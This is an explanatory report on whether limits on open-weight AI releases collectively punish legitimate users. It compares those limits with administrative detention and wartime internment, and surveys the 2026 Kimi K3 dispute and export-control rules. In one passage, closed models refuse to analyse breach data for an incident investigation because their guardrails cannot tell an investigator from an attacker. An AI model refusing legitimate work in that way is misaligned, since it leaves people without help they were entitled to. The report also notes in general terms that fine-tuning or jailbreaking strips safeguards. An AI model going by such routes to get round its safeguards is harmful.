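# Do limits on open-weight AI models collectively punish legitimate developers and users?

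## Open-weight models and the collective-punishment objection

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numerical values it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through accounts that the provider can monitor and shut down. Governments have considered restricting open-weight models because some people could use them to break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and nobody can take the weights back after publication. A release limit is any rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing, hosting or using open weights. It applies to everyone within its scope, including developers with no bad purpose and users who would never misuse a model.

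In administrative detention, the executive orders a person held without criminal trial to prevent future harm. Critics also call this practice collective punishment. Whether the objection applies to limits on releasing open-weight models depends first on how the models work and on what exactly the objection asserts.

### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is a long calculation. The software splits the user's text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Tech Policy Press describes them as a sequence of numerical values that control the model's output. The last layer produces a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Before training, the weights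 are random and the output is gibberish. To train the model, the developer's computers feed in enormous amounts of text, measure how badly the model predicted each next piece, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The model's knowledge is stored in the weights, not in rules that someone wrote down.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, called it the largest open-weight model so far. At one byte per number, the model takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Running it takes far more equipment than storing it, but Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* explains that people can run K3 on their own infrastructure or on computers they lease from a cloud provider.

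According to AI News, a closed model's weights never leave the vendor's infrastructure. Users send text in and get text back, and the provider can log, filter or refuse a request, or ban the account. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) cautions that banning misusers requires detailed monitoring of what people do with the model, and that it is unclear how much of this monitoring providers carry out. Closed-model providers still have these options, whereas the paper finds that developers of open-weight models can enforce their terms only by looking for misuse out in the world and then going to court.

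A downloader can also change the model. Fine-tuning means continuing the training from the published weights, usually with a much smaller set of examples that the downloader chooses. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Downloaders can also get around guardrails, the training or filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. If the developer trained the model to refuse, anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it to comply. If the guardrail is a separate filter program, the downloader can leave it switched off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of advanced open-weight AI, lists fine-tuning as a way around built-in safeguards, along with jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026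 in which removing the safeguards was quick and easy.

Publication is also final. A developer can delete the files from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, but copies on private drives remain. Those copies can run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't cut off access by closing an account. A safer new version replaces the old one only on the machines of people who choose to install it. People who otherwise disagree in this debate agree on this point. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign the letter, wrote in its reply that released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

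The collective-punishment objection has force because it is hard to restrict only the people who would misuse a model. A government that wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous model by controlling its release has to act before publication, when nobody knows which downloaders will misuse it. If it acts afterwards, with a rule on hosting or use, the people most likely to comply are those who were never going to do harm.

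### The objection in four premises

Administrative detention lets a state hold someone as a security threat of some kind rather than for a specific offence, according to the humanitarian organisation Diakonia. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2014) defines internment, the wartime form, as non-criminal detention based on the serious threat that a person's activity poses. Opponents argue that a system which needs no proof of individual guilt "attributes to all members of a group the actions of a few". International law has separate rules on collective punishment, which is a sanction imposed on members of a group for acts they did not personally commit.

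Carried over to AI, the complaint rests on four premises.

1. The limit attributes the misuse of a few to everyone. Attribution here means treating a person as answerable for what another member of the same group did, and the group is everybody who would publish or use open weights.
2. The burden is a punishment, and so something worse than the ordinary cost of living under a rule.
3. The authorities impose it without individual proof, that is, without evidence that this particular person did wrong or is personally dangerous.
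4. Narrower measures would do. Some other policy would prevent the same harm and leave legitimate users alone, meaning the developers, businesses, researchers and private persons who use open weights lawfully.

The premises of attribution and punishment together make the charge one of *collective punishment*. Without them, it is a more ordinary complaint that a rule is too broad, though that complaint can still be sound. Lack of individual proof is not enough on its own to support the objection. A speed limit binds careful drivers because of careless ones, without proof against anyone, yet few people would call it a sanction for other people's crashes.

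The claim about narrower measures is mostly empirical. It depends partly on marginal risk, the harm a release enables beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. If the marginal risk is small, even a light restriction may be more than the danger warrants. If it is large and nothing narrower works, a critic can still object, but only by holding that punishing the innocent is wrong whatever it prevents. That objection depends on whether the burden really is a punishment.

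No published source appears to make the comparison with detention. This report draws it from two separate debates, one about people held without trial and the other about software, and critics of release limits have not generally adopted it. The closest legal analysis, *Governing AI R&D* (2025), covers United States constitutional law and uses different categories. It classes a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, a government measure that stops expression before it happens. It also finds that an official approval system may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away from a person. This is close to the premise about individual proof. The paper treats equal protection, the guarantee against unjustified distinctions between groups, as an unlikely ground for a lawsuit.

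Parts of the objection have nonetheless been in print for years. In 2024, when California's legislature was debating Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced models, Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* complained that the bill would hold developers liable for "harmful modifications and misuse by bad actors". This complaint asserts the attribution premise on behalf of developers. The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* starts from the principle that responsibility should follow meaningful control, and criticizes the debate for treating a model's release as the only decision that counts. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) proposed narrower measures, urging governments to support open-source development and to regulate high-risk applications of AI.

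### Developers and users

Release limits burden both developers and users, but the collective-punishment objection does not fit the two groups equally well. A developer who publishes weights gives strangers a tool, so a rule against publishing them responds at least in part to the developer's own act. The developer's complaint is about being held responsible for what those strangers later choose to do.

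Would-be users have a simpler grievance, which is that a ban would apply to them regardless of their own conduct. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American AI development company, was investigating a break-in to its systems. The closed models it tried would not analyse the attack data, because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Uren, the company then did the analysis on its own hardware with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. A ban on Chinese models would have prohibited this use along with any attacker's.

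A rule can also burden developers and users unequally. An American ban on hosting Chinese models would restrict American companies that want to use Moonshot's models, but Moonshot could still publish them from China. A rule requiring American developers to get approval before publication would restrict those developers directly, but users could still turn to models released in other countries.

The force of the objection also depends heavily on what triggers the limit. A category ban applies to all open-weight models, or to all of them from one country, regardless of what each can do. A capability rule applies only to models that exceed a set level of capability or that testing has shown to be dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations favours a capability-based scheme, with stricter conditions before release for more advanced systems and, in future, access to some weights only for verified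 users with approved purposes. A capability rule requires proof about the model, whereas a critic of detention would want proof about the person.

### The Kimi K3 dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights on July 27. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the launch had revived efforts in the US government to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

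Unnamed sources told Axios that officials had considered several measures the year before. The Commerce Department had looked at putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect bar Americans from accessing their products without a licence. Security agencies had discussed an advisory discouraging companies from using the models. The White House had weighed an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, and Commerce had circulated draft supply-chain rules. Officials wary of regulation blocked all of these measures, but some of those officials had since left. Neither the White House nor Commerce responded to requests for comment.

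In public, the administration took a narrower position. It said it supported open-weight models and accused Moonshot of theft by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended "legitimate" distillation and condemned covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such copying. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models.

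Unlike the accusation in the four premises, this one concerns what one named company allegedly did, so a sanction on Moonshot could in principle rest on proof of its own conduct. American users of K3 would still lose access over conduct that nobody attributes to them.

The industry letter came out on July 24. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic missing. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and by August 2 the list had grown to 235 companies, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The letter, which Microsoft shepherded, asks policymakers to do the following:

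- widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models";
- keep ordinary distillation lawful, and deal with unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted legal and commercial frameworks.

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they reject prohibition as the response and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Their position is close to the premise about narrower measures.

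Anthropic's reply appeared on July 27, the day Moonshot published the weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* recounts that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He instead asked the United States to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment risks arise when a model does not behave as its makers intend). He added that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

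Neither document uses the word "punishment". The closest either comes to the complaint about attribution is Amodei's remark, about a ban covering American businesses, that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Critics suspected Amodei's own company of wanting the ban.

Both sides rejected a category ban, at least on paper. Anthropic's testing requirement would still limit releases, since it puts a condition on publication, but the limit would be based on capability. Just Security endorsed the testing and noted that any model that passed, including a Chinese one, could enter the American market, while those that failed could not. It was more critical of the demand for action on distillation, which it read as an indirect way of shutting out Chinese competitors.

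Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported on August 5, 2026 that the White House had left open models out of its new AI framework, which relies on voluntary cooperation by developers. The administration had not yet decided what to do about Chinese models.

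## Why detention without trial is called collective punishment

Many states use administrative detention against suspected terrorists, including India, Russia, Australia and the United States (Krebs, 2012, *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy*). Critics most often call the practice collective punishment when discussing Israel, which has detained thousands of Palestinians this way. In a typical example, a Palestinian prisoners' centre accused Israel of "a policy of collective punishment" for detaining thousands of people based only on suspicion and security reports (Prensa Latina, 2026).

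Detention on thin evidence is collective only if the authorities use the detainee's membership of a group to make up for the missing evidence. Whether they do depends on how they issue and review detention orders.

### From intelligence file to detention order

In the West Bank, the process starts with the Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service also known as the Shin Bet. Guiora (2009), who advised Israeli commanders on detention orders in the 1990s, describes the process in *More on the Israeli Model*. When the agency receives information that somebody is involved in terrorism, it can arrest the person for trial, recommend administrative detention, or leave the person free and keep watching. If it recommends detention, a military legal adviser reads the file. Guiora considered how reliable the source was, how old the information was, what the person had done before and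 how severe the danger seemed. He also asked whether the agency could declassify the material, which would make a trial possible, and whether doing so would endanger the informant. He weighed less obviously legal considerations too, such as how the community would react to the arrest of a respected leader and whether the Supreme Court was likely to intervene.

The military commander then signs the order. According to *Administrative Detention*, a guide by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, the commander needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that security requires holding the person, and an order can last up to six months. The order includes a short justification, which Guiora calls largely a general statement about the person's activity.

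A military judge must hear the case in private within eight days. The judge may set aside the ordinary rules of evidence and accept material that neither the detainee nor their lawyer sees. The judge can approve, shorten or cancel the order, and either side can appeal to a military appeals court and then to the Supreme Court. Before the order runs out, the commander can renew it on the same grounds for another six months, and can do so any number of times.

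The timetable in the Israeli Supreme Court case *Agbar v. IDF Commander in Judaea and Samaria* is typical. On March 29, 2007, the army detained a man for six months on the ground that he was active in Hamas. A military judge approved the detention order a week later, and the Supreme Court rejected the man's petition. One former detainee, whom Krebs calls Mohamed and whom Israel had held on and off for twelve years, told her, "I never knew what the case against me was."

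Two other laws cover people outside the West Bank system.

| | West Bank military order | Emergency detentions law (1979) | Unlawful combatants law (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Regional military commander | Minister of Defence | Chief of staff |
| Main targets | Palestinians in the West Bank | Israeli citizens and residents | People from Gaza, some Lebanese and Syrians |
| Length of one order | Up to six months, renewable | Up to six months, renewable | No end date needed |
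| First hearing | Within 8 days | Within 48 hours | Originally within 14 days; now up to 40 days for adults |
| Later review | At each renewal | At least every three months | Every six months |

At the start of December 2026, Israel held about 9,100 prisoners, including 2,987 administrative detainees and another 1,458 people held as unlawful combatants, according to Palestinian prisoners' groups quoted in Safa's *ارتفاع أعداد الأسرى في سجون الاحتلال إلى 9100 بينهم 79 أسيرة* (2026). The groups say these figures exclude people from Gaza whom the army holds in its own camps. Israel Prison Service data published by HaMoked, an Israeli legal aid organisation, showed 3,324 administrative detainees and 1,316 unlawful combatants in June 2026.

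The Israel Prison Service held 3,521 administrative detainees in late July 2025, according to its *Response under the Freedom of Information Act regarding Palestinian Administrative Detainees* (2025). Almost half of them, 1,729, had been detained for more than a year, including 216 who had been detained for two years or more.

### What the treaties forbid and allow

Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 prohibits collective penalties and bars punishing a protected person for an offence "he or she has not personally committed". It protects civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power. Article 4 of Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, bans collective punishments of people who take no direct part in the fighting or have stopped doing so. The official commentary on the Convention, edited by the Swiss jurist Jean Pictet in the 1950s, gives "penalties" a broad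 meaning, so that a state can't escape Article 33 by acting through military orders instead of courts.

But in 2008 the appeals chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried collective punishment as a war crime, required proof that the accused meant to punish people collectively. Under that test, a measure that affects innocent people while pursuing another aim is not that crime, even if it is unjust.

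Other articles of the Convention allow detention without trial, as an Israeli judgment reproduced in the ICRC casebook explains. Article 78 lets an occupying power intern residents of the occupied territory for security reasons. Article 42 lets a state intern foreign civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and Article 43 requires a court or administrative board to reconsider each such case at least twice a year. Pictet's commentary says that the state must have good reason to think that the person, "by his activities, knowledge or qualifications, represents a real threat". Pictet accepted membership of a hostile organisation as a reason to see a threat, but insisted that the person's own activity decides the matter. The legal scholar Deeks points out that the treaties say far less about detention in internal conflicts, and wants states to apply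 the stricter principles there too.

The treaties let a state intern someone without a trial if that person poses a danger. A state that detains people who are not individually dangerous breaks the rules on internment. It also breaks Article 33 if it is punishing them for what others did.

United Nations bodies have mostly described Israel's detention without trial in terms other than collective punishment. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention (2024) recalls its earlier finding that Israel widely uses administrative detention to detain Palestinians arbitrarily. A UN report (2023) notes that independent experts count the practice among the "foundational elements" of an apartheid regime. Both accusations concern the treatment of a population, but neither is the same legal claim as collective punishment.

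### The Lebanese prisoners

In the 1990s, Israel's Supreme Court had to decide whether the state could detain people who were not dangerous. Israeli forces had brought a group of Lebanese men to Israel in 1986 and 1987. Courts convicted them of belonging to hostile organisations and taking part in attacks on Israeli and allied Lebanese forces. After they served their sentences, Israel would normally have deported them, but it kept them in detention, at first under deportation orders and from 1991 and 1992 under the emergency law of 1979. The government agreed that the men posed no threat, but it wanted to trade them for Ron Arad, an air force navigator whose plane had gone down over Lebanon in October 1986, and for other missing soldiers.

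A panel of three Israeli Supreme Court judges upheld the detention in 1997 by two votes to one, with Aharon Barak, the court's president, in the majority. Nine judges then reheard the case, and in *Does v. Ministry of Defense* (2000) they reversed the result by six to three and ordered the men's release. Barak wrote the new majority opinion and said in it that he had changed his mind.

The statute lets the minister detain "a certain person" when national security or public safety requires it. Barak conceded that these words were broad enough to cover a man whose detention would influence somebody else. The parliamentary record didn't settle whether the law was meant to cover such a case, because the legislators had apparently never considered one. He therefore asked what purpose the law should serve in a state committed to both security and individual liberty. Detaining a dangerous person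 without trial does severe harm, but Barak thought a democracy could tolerate it as the lesser of two evils. He saw detaining a harmless person as different in kind, because it uses the person as a means to an end and makes his release depend on what other people do, whatever he does himself.

Barak adopted the principle that each person bears the weight of his own offence, which his colleague Mishael Cheshin had stated in a case about demolishing the homes of terrorists' families. He would not interpret a generally worded law as allowing the detention of harmless people. Parliament would have to grant that power explicitly, and the court would then have to test the law against Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty. He also noted that international law prohibits hostage-taking, but left open whether the prohibition was binding in Israeli courts. Even if the minister had had the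 power, Barak would have found its use disproportionate because, after so many years, he saw no reasonable possibility that keeping the men would bring Arad home.

Cheshin dissented, as did Yaakov Kedmi and Jacob Türkel. Cheshin considered the return of captured soldiers central to national security, because soldiers fight knowing that their comrades will come for them. He refused to call the detainees hostages or bargaining chips. They had knowingly joined Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and its war, so he compared them to prisoners of war, whom a state may hold until the fighting ends. He stood by what he had said about house demolitions, arguing that a terrorist's family has done nothing, whereas these men had chosen to fight. Even so, he thought the detention had to be proportionate. He had been ready to vote for release until the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence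 service, told the court about new indirect contacts with Hezbollah.

Barak and Cheshin both accepted that nobody should be held responsible for a stranger's acts. They disagreed about whether joining an armed organisation makes a person responsible for what its other members do, even after serving a sentence for joining. The majority relied on the ban on hostage-taking rather than Article 33, but its reasoning also rules out holding a detainee responsible for other members' acts, at least where the state admits that the detainee is harmless.

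### When membership counts as danger

Parliament responded in 2002 by passing the Internment of Unlawful Combatants Law. HaMoked links the law's origin to the wish to hold "bargaining chips" and notes that Israel later used it against residents of Gaza. The law defines an unlawful combatant as someone who took part in hostilities against Israel, directly or indirectly, or who is "a member of a force carrying out hostilities" and does not qualify as a prisoner of war. The chief of staff may intern such a person if release would harm state security. Under Section 7, a member's release is presumed to harm state security for as long as the force keeps fighting, unless the detainee proves otherwise.

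Read literally, these sections require the state to show only that a man belongs to the organisation. The law then presumes that he is dangerous, and he has to disprove it. The state argued for this reading in *A v. State of Israel*, the 2008 judgment in the ICRC casebook. The case concerned two men from Gaza, detained since 2002 and 2003, whom the state linked to Hezbollah. Their lawyers replied that relying on "a vague 'membership'" would make the requirement of an individual threat meaningless.

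The court, under its president Dorit Beinisch, upheld the law and left the two men in detention, but it narrowed the law's scope. The state must prove, with clear and convincing administrative evidence, that the detainee made a real contribution to the hostilities, or that he belonged to the organisation and contributed to its "cycle of hostilities" in a broad sense. A tenuous connection is not enough, and neither is a single piece of evidence about an isolated act in the distant past. The presumption in section 7 applies only after the state has proved this. Opinio Juris' *The Ten Principles of Detention* (2008) quotes the judges as saying that the law does not permit the detention of innocent people with "no real connection" to the hostilities.

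On paper this meets Pictet's standard, but the phrase "in a broad sense" is a weakness. A member need not have taken any part in the fighting, and a court can interpret "contribution" very loosely when the detainee can't see the evidence. Human Rights Watch (2017) describes a 50-year-old merchant from Gaza whom Israeli forces detained at a border crossing in 2015 while he was traveling to the West Bank for medical treatment. The court accepted the government's claim that he was a senior operative in Islamic Jihad, another armed group. He may have been, but because the evidence was secret, it was virtually impossible for him to contest the claim. When the detention comes up for renewal, the judge reviews only whether the authorities used their discretion reasonably.

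### The case for preventive detention

Defenders say that detention without trial is meant to prevent attacks, not to punish. A criminal trial judges a past offence and needs evidence that the accused can hear, but intelligence about a planned bombing may come from one informant, whose life would be in danger if the state revealed what it knew. According to Krebs, advocates claim that detention takes terrorists out of action, disrupts particular plots, deters others and allows interrogation. Deterrence fits the legal basis less well, because holding a man to deter other people uses him as a means to an end, which is close to what Barak ruled out.

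Supporters of administrative detention also say that the state decides each case individually and issues no orders against whole villages. In Guiora's account, the legal adviser could reject the agency's recommendation, and commanders changed operational decisions because they expected the Supreme Court to intervene. His *An Israeli Case for Administrative Detention* (Opinio Juris, 2009), published while the United States was deciding what to do with its own detainees, criticised the American model as largely "indefinite detention". In *Judicial Review and Administrative Detention* (Opinio Juris, 2009), he called the Israeli court's review active and concrete and said that it showed a fundamental lack of deference to the army. An army spokesman quoted by iMEdD said in August 2023 that the army uses the measure only when it has reliable information. Supporters quoted in The Jerusalem Post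 add that military judges can question the Shin Bet about its allegations, and that the state must make its case again each time an order expires. Sahar Francis, a lawyer for many detainees, told the same newspaper that the process is an affront to fundamental legal principles.

Defenders of detention without trial can also point to prisoners of war. A state may hold captured soldiers until hostilities end purely because they belong to the enemy's army, and this is not considered collective punishment. Group membership can therefore be a lawful ground for detention. But soldiers wear uniforms, and holding them as prisoners of war doesn't imply that they did anything wrong. The judges in *A v. State of Israel* acknowledged that members of terrorist organisations usually have nothing that clearly identifies them as members. The state is therefore more likely to make mistakes about who belongs,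 and someone has to find those mistakes.

If the army and the judges really do examine each person's case, detention without trial is not collective punishment. The detainee may still be treated unfairly, but he is held because he himself is thought to be dangerous, not because of what his neighbour did.

### How closely judges look

B'Tselem obtained army figures on 3,909 detention orders issued in the West Bank from January 2015 through July 2017. Military courts cancelled 48 of them, or 1.2 percent, and approved 2,953, about three quarters, without any change. In the other 908 cases, they shortened the order or barred any extension unless new information came in. Most of the orders, 2,441, extended earlier ones. B'Tselem calls the hearings a façade and says that judges mostly don't ask to see the intelligence.

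Krebs studied the level above. She had worked as a legal adviser in Beinisch's chambers, and she collected the Supreme Court's decisions on administrative detention from 2000 to 2010, including hundreds of short, unpublished ones. There were 322. She coded their outcomes and then interviewed 17 people who knew the process from different sides, among them judges, defence lawyers, state attorneys, security officials and former detainees. In none of the 322 cases did the court order a release, and in none did it openly reject the secret evidence. (The judgment on the Lebanese prisoners dates from April 2000 and did order releases, so her count must leave that rehearing out. The state had conceded there that the men were not dangerous, and the ruling did not depend on secret evidence about them.)

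The judges may have influenced cases even though the count is zero. Krebs found that detainees very often withdrew their petitions just before the hearing, and her interviews suggested that the sides bargained and that judges acted as mediators. Weak cases may have ended in a deal, leaving only the stronger ones for judgment. Commanders who expected the court to object may also have dropped some orders before signing them, as Guiora says they did. But a deal gives the detainee no finding on whether the evidence was true. *The Secret Keepers* (Krebs 2016) opens with the court's own words: "We examined the secret evidence, ex parte. It is impossible to reveal it." Krebs concluded that judges who have to play the detainee's lawyer, in a closed hearing with only the state's side present, find independent review "exceedingly challenging, if not impossible".

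After the war began in October 2023, Israel detained many more people without trial, and in December parliament passed temporary amendments to the unlawful combatants law that loosened its deadlines. The current version allows 40 days before an adult sees a judge and 30 days for a child. According to *Israeli Supreme Court Orders State to Justify Amendments to Law* (2026), a press release by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, the state has applied these rules to more than 6,000 people and released over 40 percent of them without charge. That percentage does not show how many detentions were mistakes, because the law is meant for internment rather than prosecution, and a state may free people it still thinks dangerous, as happens in exchanges for hostages.

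Verfassungsblog's *Habeas Corpus and the Strategy of “Catch Us If You Can”* (2026) reports on Ameeneh Qumber, a lawyer at HaMoked who filed more than 60 habeas corpus petitions for people from Gaza. Such a petition asks the court to make the state produce a detainee and justify the detention. Qumber has never met any of these clients. The state released each of them before the hearing, and the court then closed the case as moot. One client was Hilal al-Bashiti, a 16-year-old whom soldiers took from a food line near Rafah in June 2025.

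The petitions worked for the people concerned, but the state never had to show why it had detained them, and no one filed a petition for most detainees. Or Bassok's article documents the same pattern in dozens of rulings. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a careful file on each person, because if the army had strong evidence against these detainees, it would have had little reason to free all of them days before a judge could review it.

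The Supreme Court has lately been firmer about general policy. In June 2026 it ordered the state to justify the 40-day delay by July 19. According to The Jerusalem Post's *State ordered to justify delay in detainee court appearances*, the state argued that the number of detainees remained exceptional. It had planned to shorten the wait to 33 days, but dropped the plan because of the war with Iran and renewed ground operations in Lebanon. A week before that order, the court had ruled against the state's ban on Red Cross visits to Palestinian prisoners. Shany and Cohen (2026) call that ruling belated in *Justice Delayed, Justice Denied?*.

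Individual cases still look much as Krebs described them. QOSHE's *Supreme Court rejects appeal of Gaza hospital chief* reports that the court rejected the appeal of Hussam Abu Safiya, a hospital director whom Israel describes as a Hamas officer. The court based its decision on classified material that neither he nor his lawyers saw, and it will not publish its reasons.

### Where the charge fits

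The wartime internment of Japanese Americans is a clear case of a government treating group membership as evidence of danger. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let military commanders exclude people from areas they designated. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, used it against everyone of Japanese ancestry there. The government moved about 120,000 people into camps. Roughly two thirds were American citizens, and many were children. DeWitt had written that "the Japanese race is an enemy race". He treated the absence of sabotage as a sign that sabotage was coming, so no fact about an individual could count in that person's favour.

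The government said that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal, and the Supreme Court accepted this in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In his dissent, Justice Frank Murphy made almost the same objection that critics of administrative detention make now. He wrote that inferring a group's disloyalty from the disloyalty of some members denies that "individual guilt is the sole basis for deprivation of rights". The government's policy in Hawaii also weakened its claim of necessity. Hawaii was much closer to the fighting, and people of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of its population, yet the authorities interned only about one percent of those people.

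On the day of the *Korematsu* decision, the Supreme Court also ruled in *Ex parte Endo* that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it conceded was loyal. The justices reached this result by reading the government's powers narrowly, as Barak did half a century later. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid each surviving detainee 20,000 dollars.

"Collective punishment" fits as a moral description, because people lost their homes, their businesses and years of liberty over what the government feared from others who shared their ancestry. Strictly speaking, though, DeWitt called his victims dangerous rather than guilty of a past crime. Article 33 also did not yet exist, and it would not have protected American citizens from their own government.

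No Israeli detention law openly authorizes collective punishment. The West Bank order and the 1979 law both refer to "a certain person", and the Supreme Court has read the 2002 law to require an individual threat. The charge has to rest on how the laws are used, and it fits some cases much better than others. +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data* reports that the army's own records list as militants only about one in four of the Gaza detainees held as unlawful combatants. A person can fall under the 2002 law without belonging to an armed wing, so the other three quarters are not necessarily all innocent. But if the state can't say what most of them contributed to the fighting, the most likely explanation for their detention is that they were men from Gaza in a place the army was searching.

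The treatment of Israeli settlers supports the same conclusion. The Jerusalem Post reports that Defence Minister Israel Katz cancelled the administrative detention orders against Jews in the West Bank and released those detained, and that the Shin Bet criticised the decision. An honest test of individual danger would free some settlers and some Palestinians, rather than all the detained settlers while thousands of Palestinians stayed in prison.

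When review is nominal, it doesn't separate well-founded detention orders from guesses based on where someone lives and whom he knows. If a judge approves nearly every order, on evidence that the detainee cannot answer, outsiders can't tell which kind an order is, and often the judge can't either. That does not prove that every detainee is being punished for somebody else's acts. A man whose file shows that he was building a bomb, and whose judge questioned the agency about its sources, can still object that he never had a trial, but not that he is in prison for what his neighbours did.

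## The limits on open-weight release that exist or have been proposed

As of early December 2026, developers can legally publish open-weight models in the United States, the European Union and China. Officials and legislators have considered five kinds of limit: category bans, capability rules, export controls, bans on hosting or business use, and sanctions on named developers. These overlap, since an export control can have a capability threshold and a hosting ban can cover every model from one country.

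Limits on open-weight release are defined by a model, a company, a country or an amount of computing power, whereas a detention order must name a person. The limits differ widely in what the government must show before it acts and in who can contest the decision.

### Category bans

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the clearest American example of a blanket limit in January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, regardless of its capabilities. Downloading weights from a Chinese laboratory is arguably an import, so the bill could have made ordinary users criminals. It has not become law.

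The idea returned after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that by July 2026 the discussion in Washington had moved toward banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that name the country. Under such a ban, the government would only have to show where a model came from. A company could argue that its model was not Chinese, but proving that the model was harmless would not exempt it.

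Even a model's origin is hard to define. Developers have posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen. A ban on Chinese models that covered derivatives would affect many developers with no other connection to China, but anyone could evade a ban that exempted derivatives by slightly retraining a Chinese model and publishing it under a new name.

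The US government's main study of open weights advised against restricting them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 requested the study, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency judged open weights by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government gather evidence, decide in advance which findings would call for action, and restrict particular models if those findings appeared. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the agency's conclusion about the evidence is out of date, but its procedure still applies. Under that procedure, the government would restrict models based on their capabilities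 if the danger grew, and would have no basis for banning open weights as a category.

### Export controls

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. For open weights, such controls differ little from a ban, even though domestic use stays legal. Posting a file on a public website makes it available in every country at once, so a licence requirement for exports becomes a licence requirement for publication. A developer could comply only by checking the identity of each downloader, and Just Security objects that this would mean "destroying the core of open access".

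American export law has long excluded published material, so a technology that anyone can obtain without restriction generally falls outside the regulations. In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to require licences for exporting AI systems that threaten national security, and removed legal obstacles to controlling open-source models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it never became law. Meanwhile, officials were considering where to set a threshold, and CEPA's *Curbing Code* reported early signs that they would base it on computing power.

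In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued *The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications). The rule required a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries.

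But the rule applied only to closed models. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source development outside the controls. A company might need a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer, but it could publish the same weights without one. The only American rule on exporting weights in general therefore treated open developers better than closed ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. According to Cheung and Wang, nothing had replaced it by August 2026, and the US government had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

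The broadest export control on AI models so far also applied to closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide. The department later lifted the requirement.

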